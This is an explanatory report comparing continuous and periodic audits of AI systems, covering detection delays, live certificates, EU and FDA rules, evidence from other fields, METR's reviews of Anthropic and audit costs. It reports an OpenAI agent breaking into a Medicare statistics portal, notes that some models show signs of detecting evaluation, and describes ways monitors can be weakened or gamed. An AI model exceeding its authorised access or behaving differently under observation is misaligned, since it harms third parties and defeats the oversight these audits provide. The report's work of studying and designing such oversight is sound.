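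TAIP is still mainly a design. Lupo and colleagues illustrated it by mapping one of the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. They also rated TAIP as ready for continuous use, but on a scale they had developed themselves. The rating shows that the design includes the parts they consider necessary, but not that an audit built this way would find more faults.

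The threshold needs care because frequent checks often rely on small samples. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply every week and the tool treats them alike. The women's impact ratio for the top 100 places will fall below 0.8 by chance in about 12% of weeks. If the software pools four weeks of results, the pooled ratio will fall below 0.8 only about 1.4% of the time. But pooling also makes a real problem that begins in the fourth week harder to see at first, because three weeks of normal results dilute it.

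### How long does a failure go unnoticed?

Checking more often can make up for a weak test, within limits. Suppose the software checks the tool every *T* weeks, and each check has a probability *p* of catching an existing failure, independently of earlier checks. A failure that begins at a random time will wait *T*/2 weeks on average for the first check. It takes 1/*p* checks on average to catch it, so the failure lasts for another 1/*p* − 1 intervals after the first check:

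average delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

An annual audit that catches every failure (*T* = 52, *p* = 1) has an average delay of 26 weeks. A weekly check that catches a failure only one time in five has an average delay of 1 × (5 − 0.5), or 4.5 weeks. The weekly check would have a shorter average delay than the annual audit even if it caught a failure only 4% of the time.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the checks are independent. If a check that "catches one failure in five" has a 20% chance of detecting any given failure each week, perhaps because it examines a random sample of applications, the 4.5-week figure applies. But the check might instead always detect one type of failure and never detect the other four. If all five types are equally common, it would then find a fifth of failures after half a week on average and never find the rest. A vendor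 that planted known faults and counted how many a single check caught would get 20% in both cases, and would have to repeat the check on the same faults to tell which case applies.

The carers' problem belongs to the second case. With no indicator for career breaks, *p* is zero and the delay has no end.

The formula also covers only the time until the fault is detected. If nobody reads the alert for three weeks and the vendor then needs two more to correct the fault, applicants face an unfair tool for an average of 9.5 weeks instead of 4.5.

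Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. Suppose the software checks 20 indicators every week, and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The auditor can then expect 20 × 52 × 0.05 = 52 false alarms a year. If the indicators are independent, about 64% of weeks will have at least one. An auditor who has already closed fifty false alarms may close the next alarm without investigating it.

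One remedy is to raise an alarm only if an indicator fails two weeks in a row. If each week's result is independent, this cuts false alarms to two or three a year. It works well for a strong indicator that catches a failure 80% of the time, since the average delay rises only from 0.75 weeks to 2.3. But for an indicator that catches a failure only 20% of the time, the average delay rises from 4.5 weeks to 29.5, which is longer than with the perfect annual audit. Weak indicators therefore need better data or closer human review before anyone applies this rule to them.

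### Live certificates

A live certificate is one that the certifier suspends or downgrades when the conditions for it no longer hold. Certifiers can also suspend an ordinary certificate, but they may not learn of a problem until the next surveillance audit. With a live certificate, the certifier can act on results from a continuous audit at any time.

Suppose the supermarket chain buys the ranking tool with a live certificate for version 4.2. The certificate requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for women, a weekly data feed and no unapproved model changes. In June the ratio drops to 0.71, and the status in the certifier's public register changes to "under review". The auditor finds that the vendor has started giving extra weight to night-shift experience, which fewer of the women have. The certifier suspends the certificate for warehouse jobs, where the vendor can't justify the change,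 and leaves it valid for other jobs. In July the vendor removes the extra weight, the ratio recovers and the certifier restores the full certificate.

Software could safely make the first change of status, to "under review", as long as that status carries no penalty. Letting software suspend the certificate would be risky, because with the 20 indicators above, a fair tool would have its certificate suspended in most weeks of the year. A person should decide whether to suspend it, under a deadline so that the review can't go on indefinitely.

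A missing data feed should also change the status. Otherwise, a vendor that expected a bad result could disconnect the feed and keep its certificate. Buyers need to check the register, themselves or through their own software, because a copy of the certificate in a sales brochure will still show "valid" after a suspension.

Lupo and colleagues propose replacing the static certificate with a continuously updated signal. They borrow the idea from cybersecurity, where companies monitor their "posture", or how well their defences are working at any moment. Results for single claims would combine into a result for the system, then into one for the organisation. They compare this to a supermarket bill, which reduces many different items to one total. Regulators could eventually follow these results directly.

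Fairness and security have no common unit, so their results can't be added up like the prices of bread and soap on a bill. If the vendor's tool passes on nine claims and fails on the one about women, an overall "pass" would hide the failure, and an overall "fail" wouldn't show the buyer what went wrong. A live certificate would be more useful if the register showed the result for each claim separately, with the date of its last check.

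### Post-market monitoring in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, though it does not require live certificates. Springlex's annotated copy of Article 72, *Post-market monitoring by providers*, describes this duty as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation.

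A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that monitoring should, where relevant, cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. This could help with harms that arise from interactions between systems that each pass their own tests. The recital also describes monitoring as key for systems that keep learning after they are sold. It excludes sensitive operational data from police and other law enforcement authorities, so providers may know less about some of the uses that affect people most.

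When the Act was still a proposal, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) argued in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* that both procedures in the title were forms of auditing. That is reasonable if "auditing" means any structured comparison of a system's behaviour with a norm. But post-market monitoring differs from a continuous audit because the provider monitors its own system and does not have to give the results to an independent auditor. "Experience" is a broad word, though, and can include complaints, so a provider that reads them could learn about the carers without having an indicator for career breaks.

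Providers have a lot of freedom in how they monitor their systems. The original Act required the Commission to issue a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. According to the legislative tracker BILL, the Digital Omnibus replaced the template with guidance. Providers can now adapt their plans more easily to different products, but buyers and regulators will find the plans harder to compare.

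It is also unclear when the duty begins. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) says the postponed dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, apply to obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Article 72 is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists monitoring as compulsory since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so a provider could argue that it has no monitoring duty until those rules apply.

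### Changes planned in advance

Monitoring often leads to changes, and a change can invalidate the original assessment. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128* says that a high-risk system should count as new and undergo a new conformity assessment if its intended purpose changes or if another change, such as a new software architecture, may affect its compliance.

This rule would be unworkable if applied strictly to a system that adjusts itself every day. Article 43(4) of the Act, as myctrl.tools reproduces it, therefore exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

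Suppose the ranking tool learns from recruiters' decisions. The vendor could state in its documentation that the tool will update its weights every month, using only decisions from the past year, and that an update will go live only if the impact ratios stay above 0.8. Updates within these limits would need no new assessment. Replacing the language model with another company's, or using the tool to choose staff for redundancy, probably would need one. For hiring tools, however, the vendor carries out the assessment itself, so it writes and approves the plan and decides whether a later change falls within it.

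The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices, with more outside control. Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans, and the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and it assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

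For example, a plan for software that detects tumours might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner, provided the software still finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. If a retrained version found only 90%, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The FDA can reject a poor test before anyone relies on it, but nobody outside the company has that role for a hiring tool in the EU. The FDA's approach also depends on choosing the right test in advance. A new version could find 93% of tumours overall and still do worse than the old one for patients whom the test set barely includes.

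The Digital Omnibus also gives some vendors a reason to avoid changes. If a vendor lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new duties begin, it may keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that discovered the carers' problem in 2028 might have to redesign its tool to fix it, and would then have to bring the whole tool up to the Act's requirements, which would cost more than leaving the carers at the bottom.

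## Do continuous audits hold up better than periodic ones?

An audit is resilient if its verdict stays true when the system, its use or the incentives around it change, or if the auditor quickly withdraws a verdict that no longer holds. Four tests help to judge this: how soon the audit detects drift, whether it uncovers unlisted harms, how well it resists gaming, and whether the auditor stays independent over time. Continuous audits tend to detect drift sooner and leave companies less unmonitored time to exploit. Running an audit more often does little to uncover unlisted harms or keep the auditor independent.

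The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned similar AI systems to yearly or continuous audits and compared the harm they did. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, observed that few researchers had addressed AI auditing and even fewer had studied it empirically, and urged academics to test how well audits work because governments and technology companies both have an interest in promoting them. Researchers have since examined New York City's bias audits in detail, but those audits are yearly, with no continuous ones for comparison. Lupo and colleagues argue that audits at a single point in time can't keep up with AI agents, but they rely on reasoning and an analogy with cybersecurity rather than a measured difference in harm. The measured evidence comes mostly from medicine, accounting and inspections.

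### Detecting drift

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate how quickly audit findings go out of date at companies that build the most capable models. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people find new ways around its safeguards and developers change its design. Findings about access controls and logs last longer, and those about who can stop a release last longest. These ratings are judgements, but the pace of releases makes them plausible. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who examined one a year would cover fewer than a third of them.

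The nearest measured evidence comes from hospitals, which have used predictive software for years and eventually learn which patients fell ill. In early 2020, staff at 24 American hospitals were getting warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a model made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan counted the alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled routine operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

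A program that counted alerts would have detected this within days, while an auditor who had visited in January might not have learned of it for a year. But the count couldn't show whether the model had become less accurate, because the remaining patients were also sicker on average. To find that out, someone still had to compare the alerts with the patients' outcomes.

Some monitors miss changes in the data a model receives. Ali Kore and colleagues (2024) tested several on almost 240,000 chest X-rays from Canadian hospitals, using the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. The diagnostic model's accuracy stayed about the same on the conditions it had learned to recognise, so a monitor that tracked only accuracy raised no alarm. A monitor that compared new images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the change, but how well it worked depended heavily on the number of images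 and on which patients they came from.

Either monitor can mislead an auditor who relies on it alone. Accuracy matters more to patients, but measuring it requires a confirmed diagnosis, which may take weeks. Images are available at once, but they can change for harmless reasons, such as a new scanner. For the ranking tool, a monitor similar to the image monitor could compare this month's applications with last month's, long before anyone knows which new employees are good at their jobs.

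Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled, 182 times in total, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, before a first annual audit would have been due. But a fault that appears early may have been there from the start. Many of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial, so better testing before sale might have prevented some recalls that a continuous audit would only have made happen sooner.

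Accounting provides field evidence on fraud, which also gets worse the longer it goes unnoticed. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners based its 2024 report on a survey of its members, covering 1,921 cases they had investigated. Frauds were at least 50% shorter and less costly at organisations that proactively analysed their data than at those that did not. The same was true of organisations that carried out surprise audits. Well-run organisations are more likely to do both, so the survey can't show how much either one helped, and it gives no clear reason to prefer constant analysis to occasional surprise audits.

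All this assumes that the monitor is working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed in a report on the risks from its models that its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A classifier that doesn't cover part of a system raises no alarms there, and a reader of the results can easily take this as a sign that nothing is wrong. An auditor can guard against this by regularly planting a harmless test case that should set off an alarm.

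### Finding harms nobody listed

The Epic model ran in hundreds of hospitals before Wong, Singh and colleagues published a thorough outside test of it in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and checked which patients had developed sepsis.

At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It set off alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

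Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, and later released a revised version. The study also covered only one hospital. But its main finding did not depend on drift, since the model may have performed this badly from the first day. In that case, software that compared each week's alerts with the previous week's would have shown no change. Outsiders with access to patients' records found the problem by checking the alerts against those records once.

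Fraud investigators also depend heavily on people who notice something odd. In the 2024 survey, 43% of the frauds were discovered through a tip, often from an employee, compared with about 5% through automated monitoring and 3% through an external audit. The comparison is unfair to monitoring, because many of the organisations had none that was automated, and frauds that monitoring deters never become cases. Still, an employee can report a suspicious supplier even if no one has written a rule to detect one.

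Monitors that check for any unusual change can partly make up for a closed list. The X-ray monitor had no category for COVID-19 but still detected that something was different. Such a monitor might detect a sudden rise in the number of carers applying for jobs at the supermarket chain. It would probably miss the original problem, because carers had been applying and ending up at the bottom all along.

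A yearly audit might find the problem if the auditors spent two days reading complaints and interviewing rejected applicants, and so might a continuous audit if complaints went to someone with time to investigate.

### Resisting gaming

For years, many American air pollution monitors measured fine particles only one day in six, on dates published in advance. Using satellite data, the economist Eric Zou (2021) found that the air was about 1.6% cleaner on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The gap was larger when a city was at risk of breaking federal limits, and cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. Monitoring every day removes the opportunity to pollute more on unmonitored days.

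Auditors could instead keep the dates secret, but the evidence for surprise visits is mixed. In a Danish trial, Ehlers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. The inspectors checked 113 indicators of good practice and recorded 0.6 percentage points fewer failings on the unannounced visits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about 1.3 points from surprise visits.

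Perhaps the hospitals couldn't have fixed much in the weeks before an announced visit, or perhaps they had little to hide, since they had all volunteered for the trial. The incentives were very different at PIP, the French implant maker that hid industrial silicone before its auditors arrived. Unannounced visits are probably most useful when a company can remove the evidence quickly and would lose a lot if an inspector saw it. Both are true of software. A vendor can switch a ranking tool to a fairer model for the afternoon of an audit and switch it back afterwards.

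Even a surprise inspection changes behaviour once it begins. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared deaths among patients admitted to American hospitals during 1,984 unannounced inspections with deaths among those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the patients admitted during inspections had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it suggests that staff took more care while inspectors were present. An auditor who stays for a few days may therefore see better work than usual. The study can't show whether staff would stay that careful under permanent observation or get used to it.

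Continuous monitors can also make false reporting harder. Chinese cities replaced air pollution monitoring that local officials could manipulate with automated stations that sent readings straight to the central government. Reported levels of larger particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, which suggests that officials had been under-reporting (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022). But in 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into automated monitors to filter the air, and a court later sent them to prison.

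In AI audits, the same weakness lies in the data feed, which the vendor usually controls. An insider can also weaken an automated monitor, according to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

Continuous audits have a clear advantage over tests when the system may detect that it is being examined, as some AI models show signs of doing and Volkswagen's engine software was built to do. If the audit uses every real decision, there is no separate test in which the system can behave differently. The disadvantage is that the vendor sees the results constantly and can tune its tool to them. The vendor could keep women's impact ratio for the top 100 places just above 0.8 every week while letting the ratio for the top 50 fall. An auditor making a single visit with an unfamiliar test would be more likely to discover this.

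### Staying independent

An auditor who works with the same company for years may become less critical. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers in 66 countries, in which auditors looked for child labour, unsafe buildings and other breaches of the buyers' codes of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had been to the factory before, and fewer if the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. Returning auditors may have found fewer problems partly because factories had fixed the earlier ones, though the researchers tried to allow for this.

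In a continuous audit, the person who reads the software's alerts deals with the vendor's engineers every week and depends on them to explain each anomaly, so that person might become friendly with them. A company that wants both regular contact and a fresh view could replace the person and keep the software.

METR examined Anthropic several times in 2026 on different terms, so its work offers a rare chance to see how access and independence affect an audit of an AI developer.

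In May, METR (2026) published a review of a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report.

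The later work differed mainly in what METR could see. In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR published two more documents on 5 November. The main one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

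| Published in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit METR's draft, which METR then approved |
| October | Anthropic's internal version of the August report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| November | Internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so |

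METR's team worked on the November assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models.

Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

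The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording hid how close Anthropic thought it was to its early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the second of the November documents, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

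METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Anthropic's figure measures something different. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes it as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2, and AI would be speeding up the work by a factor of about 1.7. METR's estimate therefore doesn't prove that the August sentence was false. That sentence was misleading mainly because it left out the doubts in the private version.

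Access clearly mattered here, because someone who read the public report every day would never have found the private estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could support the view that progress had not lastingly accelerated, but adding the unreleased ones made it untenable. Independence mattered as well, because Anthropic's staff already had all this information and chose the weaker wording. The May review shows that an outsider with much less access can also find serious flaws by reading an argument closely.

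The case doesn't show exactly how much each factor contributed, because the November assessment had more access than the October review but also more time and a different subject. Timing had some effect too. METR published its correction nearly twelve weeks after Anthropic's report, and almost four months after the date of the models it described. More frequent reviews with the same access could have shortened that delay.

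Anthropic also kept considerable control. It could decline METR's requests for information, and METR did not get to try the unreleased models. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help rivals move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean that outsiders can't check the conclusions, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A live feed of the same data would have the same weakness if only METR could see it.

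### Detection and disclosure

An audit that finds a problem quickly is of limited use if the people at risk don't hear about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that the company was using internally broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It retrieved some non-public data, although OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

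Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents released in parliament. In Australian time, the delays were as follows:

| Stage | Ended on | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| From the internal record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to someone at the agency reading it | 11 September | 1 |
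| From reading it to confirming the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 |
| From confirmation to informing the prime minister's office | 19 September | 4 |

Only the 54 days in the first row are a delay in detection. OpenAI had records of the agent's actions throughout, but its security team found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says that a separate July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face prompted the review. Software that checked each run might have raised an alarm the same day, if somebody had thought to include unauthorised access among its checks.

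Even instant detection would not have shortened the 29 days in which OpenAI knew and the agency did not. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. That reason has some merit, because early reports are often wrong and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the vulnerability was still there when Services Australia checked in September, so anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

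A continuous audit would have shortened the second delay only if its alerts had also gone to someone outside OpenAI with a duty to pass them on. For the ranking tool, the supermarket chain could write this into its contract, with a deadline of, say, three days for a preliminary warning and a month for the full explanation. The contract would also need to name the person who receives the warning. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

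## What do continuous audits cost, and can a mixed schedule lower the cost?

A continuous audit usually detects drift sooner than an annual one, but somebody has to pay for it in all the weeks when nothing goes wrong. Kemell and Vakkuri (2024), in *What Is the Cost of AI Ethics?*, write that the cost of building AI ethically remains unclear, partly because companies have no settled way of doing the work. They borrow a distinction from software quality between the initial investment, the cost of keeping the process going, and any revenue or savings that result. For a continuous audit of the ranking tool, the costs might fall as follows:

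| Cost | When it arises | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, data feeds and test software | Mostly at the start | Vendor |
| Repairs when the model or a file format changes | Every year | Vendor |
| Staff who understand both auditing and the tool | Every year | Vendor and auditor |
| Reviewing alarms | Every week | Auditor, with help from the vendor's engineers |
| Secure access for outsiders | At the start and for each new auditor | Vendor and auditor |
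| Reading results and acting on them | Every week | Customers and regulators |

The vendor will probably pass some of its costs on to customers such as the supermarket chain. Applicants don't pay for the audit, but they bear most of the harm if a fault goes unnoticed.

Secure access is expensive because a thief could steal confidential material from the auditor as well as from the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest lending auditors monitored computers or having them work on the company's premises. They also describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected hardware to keep each side's material hidden from the other. So far, this has been tried only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

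Regulators have limited capacity to use the results of continuous audits. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU expects member states to supervise companies and enforce the AI Act while also advising them and encouraging innovation. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), no notified body had been formally designated under the Act by early 2026. New York City's enforcement agency missed most of the potential violations in the yearly audits of 32 companies, so it would have struggled to handle weekly results.

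### Where the effort went at AstraZeneca

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) is a rare account of how much work an AI audit takes. For 12 months, Mökander and Floridi watched the drug company AstraZeneca prepare for and go through an audit in 2021. They joined weekly meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees and used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects.

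AstraZeneca spent over six months agreeing on its ethical principles and another year introducing them. About four full-time staff coordinated this work during 2020 and 2021. The external audit then took 14 weeks, and AstraZeneca's employees spent around 2,000 hours giving the auditors documents and answering their questions. The auditors' fee was an additional cost (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022, *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance*).

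Two thousand hours is roughly one person's working year. If the four coordinators worked throughout both years, they put in about eight working years. So most of the effort went into preparing what the auditors would examine, and a company would need to do much of that work however often it planned to repeat the audit.

Some of the difficulties would be just as great for a continuous audit. AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose which projects they examined. Continuous auditing software also can't monitor systems that nobody has listed. The company bought some systems from suppliers and could not always see the data behind them. One employee had asked a partner for such data "without success".

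The audit was fairly light and included no technical tests of any model. One participant said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Adding tests would have raised the cost. But the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, which a background data feed might not do.

AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and three of the second paper's authors worked for the company. Neither paper measured whether the audit made any AI system safer or fairer, so they are much better evidence on costs than on benefits.

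### Estimates for the EU AI Act

Mökander and Floridi compare these costs with a European Commission estimate for the AI Act, which was then a proposal. The Commission expected certification to cost €16,800–23,000 per system on average, or 10–14% of the cost of developing the system. This implies a development cost of only about €165,000. Critics thought the Commission's estimate was too low.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher estimates, of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of development costs. These two figures match only for a system that cost about €2.4 million to develop, though the paper treats them as expressing the same burden. A small vendor could therefore badly misjudge the cost by applying the €400,000 figure to its own tool, or the Commission's average to a much larger one.

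All these numbers are forecasts. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, so nobody yet knows what companies will pay, or how much of that they will spend on monitoring systems after sale.

### When does earlier detection pay for itself?

A simple calculation shows how much a continuous audit can cost before it stops being worthwhile. The delays come from the earlier formula for how long a failure goes unnoticed, and all the other numbers are invented.

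Suppose the ranking tool develops a serious fault once every two years, and each fault causes €20,000 of harm a week. An annual audit that catches every fault would find it after 26 weeks on average. A weekly check that has a one-in-five chance of catching a fault each time would find it after an average of 4.5 weeks, which is 21.5 weeks earlier.

highest extra cost worth paying per year = 0.5 × €20,000 × 21.5 = €215,000

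This limit has to cover every cost the continuous audit adds, including the time people spend reviewing alarms. If there are 52 false alarms a year and each takes six hours of work at €80 an hour, false alarms alone would use up about €25,000.

The limit is proportional to each of the three numbers. If faults occur once in ten years, it drops to €43,000. Repair time makes no difference as long as it is the same under both audits.

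The share of faults that the weekly check can detect matters just as much. Suppose there are five equally common types of fault, and the weekly check always detects one type but never the other four. The vendor keeps its annual audit to find the rest. It finds a fifth of the faults 25.5 weeks earlier and the others no earlier. The average gain is 5.1 weeks, which justifies spending only €51,000 a year.

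The vendor also has less reason to pay than this calculation suggests. If it bears only a tenth of the harm, through lost customers or legal claims, the €215,000 audit is worth €21,500 to the vendor. The other €193,500 would benefit applicants, but they have no say in the vendor's budget. A law or a large customer would have to make the vendor take applicants' losses into account.

The weekly harm is the hardest number to estimate. It includes lost wages, which can be measured in money, but also the injustice of being turned down for a job because of time spent caring for a parent, which two reasonable people could value very differently.

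Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design. The estimate supports early checks more than continuous audits, which mostly find faults after a system is in use.

### Fresh findings and busy staff

Gomez and colleagues explain why companies rarely keep audit findings current by repeating full audits more often. A formal internal audit often takes several weeks of preparation, interviews and reporting, and the same engineers and safety staff have to answer the questions each time. If auditors come back too soon, costs rise and people suffer from "assurance fatigue". Across industries, companies usually audit high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three.

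The trade-off is particularly awkward for companies that build the most capable AI models. According to Gomez and colleagues, audits of who makes decisions are the cheapest. Audits of a model's behaviour cost the most because they need scarce specialists and repeated tests, and their findings also go out of date fastest. The extra cost may be smaller at companies that already let outsiders test their models before release, since they have much of the necessary equipment.

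Automation can reduce work for the staff under audit, because software collects logs that an auditor would otherwise request by hand. But engineers have to build and maintain the data feeds, and many internal audit teams lack the skills to use them. The collected data also needs protection. Gomez and colleagues therefore regard continuous auditing as the least disruptive option for the staff under audit and the most technically demanding.

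### A mixed schedule

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each matter about as often as it changes. Their plan is for developers of the most capable models, but it could work for the ranking tool too:

| Matter | Pace of change | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release, and how staff handle complaints | Slow | In-depth review once or twice a year |
| A new model, a new use such as promotions, or a serious incident | Occasional | Review whenever it happens |
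| Settings, impact ratios and the mix of applicants | Fast | Automated checks all the time |

A slow-changing matter may deserve more frequent checks than its rate of change suggests if a failure would be disastrous. One lead auditor should also combine the findings, because a fault may not be visible in any single one. For instance, a small fall in an impact ratio might mean little until an interviewer learns that the vendor has stopped reading complaints.

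Reviews triggered by events need a clear definition of the event. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how large a change should require a new assessment. If the vendor decides, it can call every change minor. Automated checks can help by alerting the auditor whenever the model version changes, even if the vendor calls the change minor. Gomez and colleagues describe "rapid assurance" reviews, which take six to eight weeks and cover a narrow question. They warn that such reviews can burden people already busy dealing with an incident.

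Whether a mixed schedule saves money depends on what it is compared with. In another invented example, an in-depth audit of the ranking tool takes 600 hours of the vendor's and auditor's time at €80 an hour. The mixed schedule includes one such audit a year, two triggered reviews of 100 hours each, eight hours a week for alarms and other upkeep, and €60,000 a year for software. The last two columns are based on the earlier figures for faults and harm, and on the assumption that an in-depth audit finds every fault.

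| Schedule | Yearly cost | Extra cost over annual audit | Value of earlier detection if checks can catch any fault | Value if checks can catch only one type in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth audit every year | €48,000 | – | – | – |
| In-depth audit every quarter | €192,000 | €144,000 | €195,000 | €195,000 |
| Mixed schedule | €157,000 | €109,000 | €215,000 | €51,000 |

The mixed schedule costs less than quarterly audits but more than three times as much as an annual audit. In the example, it is the best choice if the automated checks can catch every kind of fault. If they can catch only one kind in five, it costs more than it is worth, and quarterly audits are better despite their higher price. The example slightly understates the value of the mixed schedule because it ignores faults that the triggered reviews would find early, but it also overstates the value of in-depth audits,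 which in reality miss some faults.

A vendor could find out which column applies to it by first trying a cheap prototype of the checks on several types of planted faults.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit costs also depends on how much its readers want to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most capable models. They give the costs below as loose estimates "with very high uncertainty", and the forecasts of readiness date from January 2026:

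| Level | Typical work | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of tests, staff interviews and internal records, with some continuous monitoring | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of access to all models and decisions, with extensive monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
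| AAL-4, very high | Constant verification, including hardware checks and surprise inspections, that assumes the company may be cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

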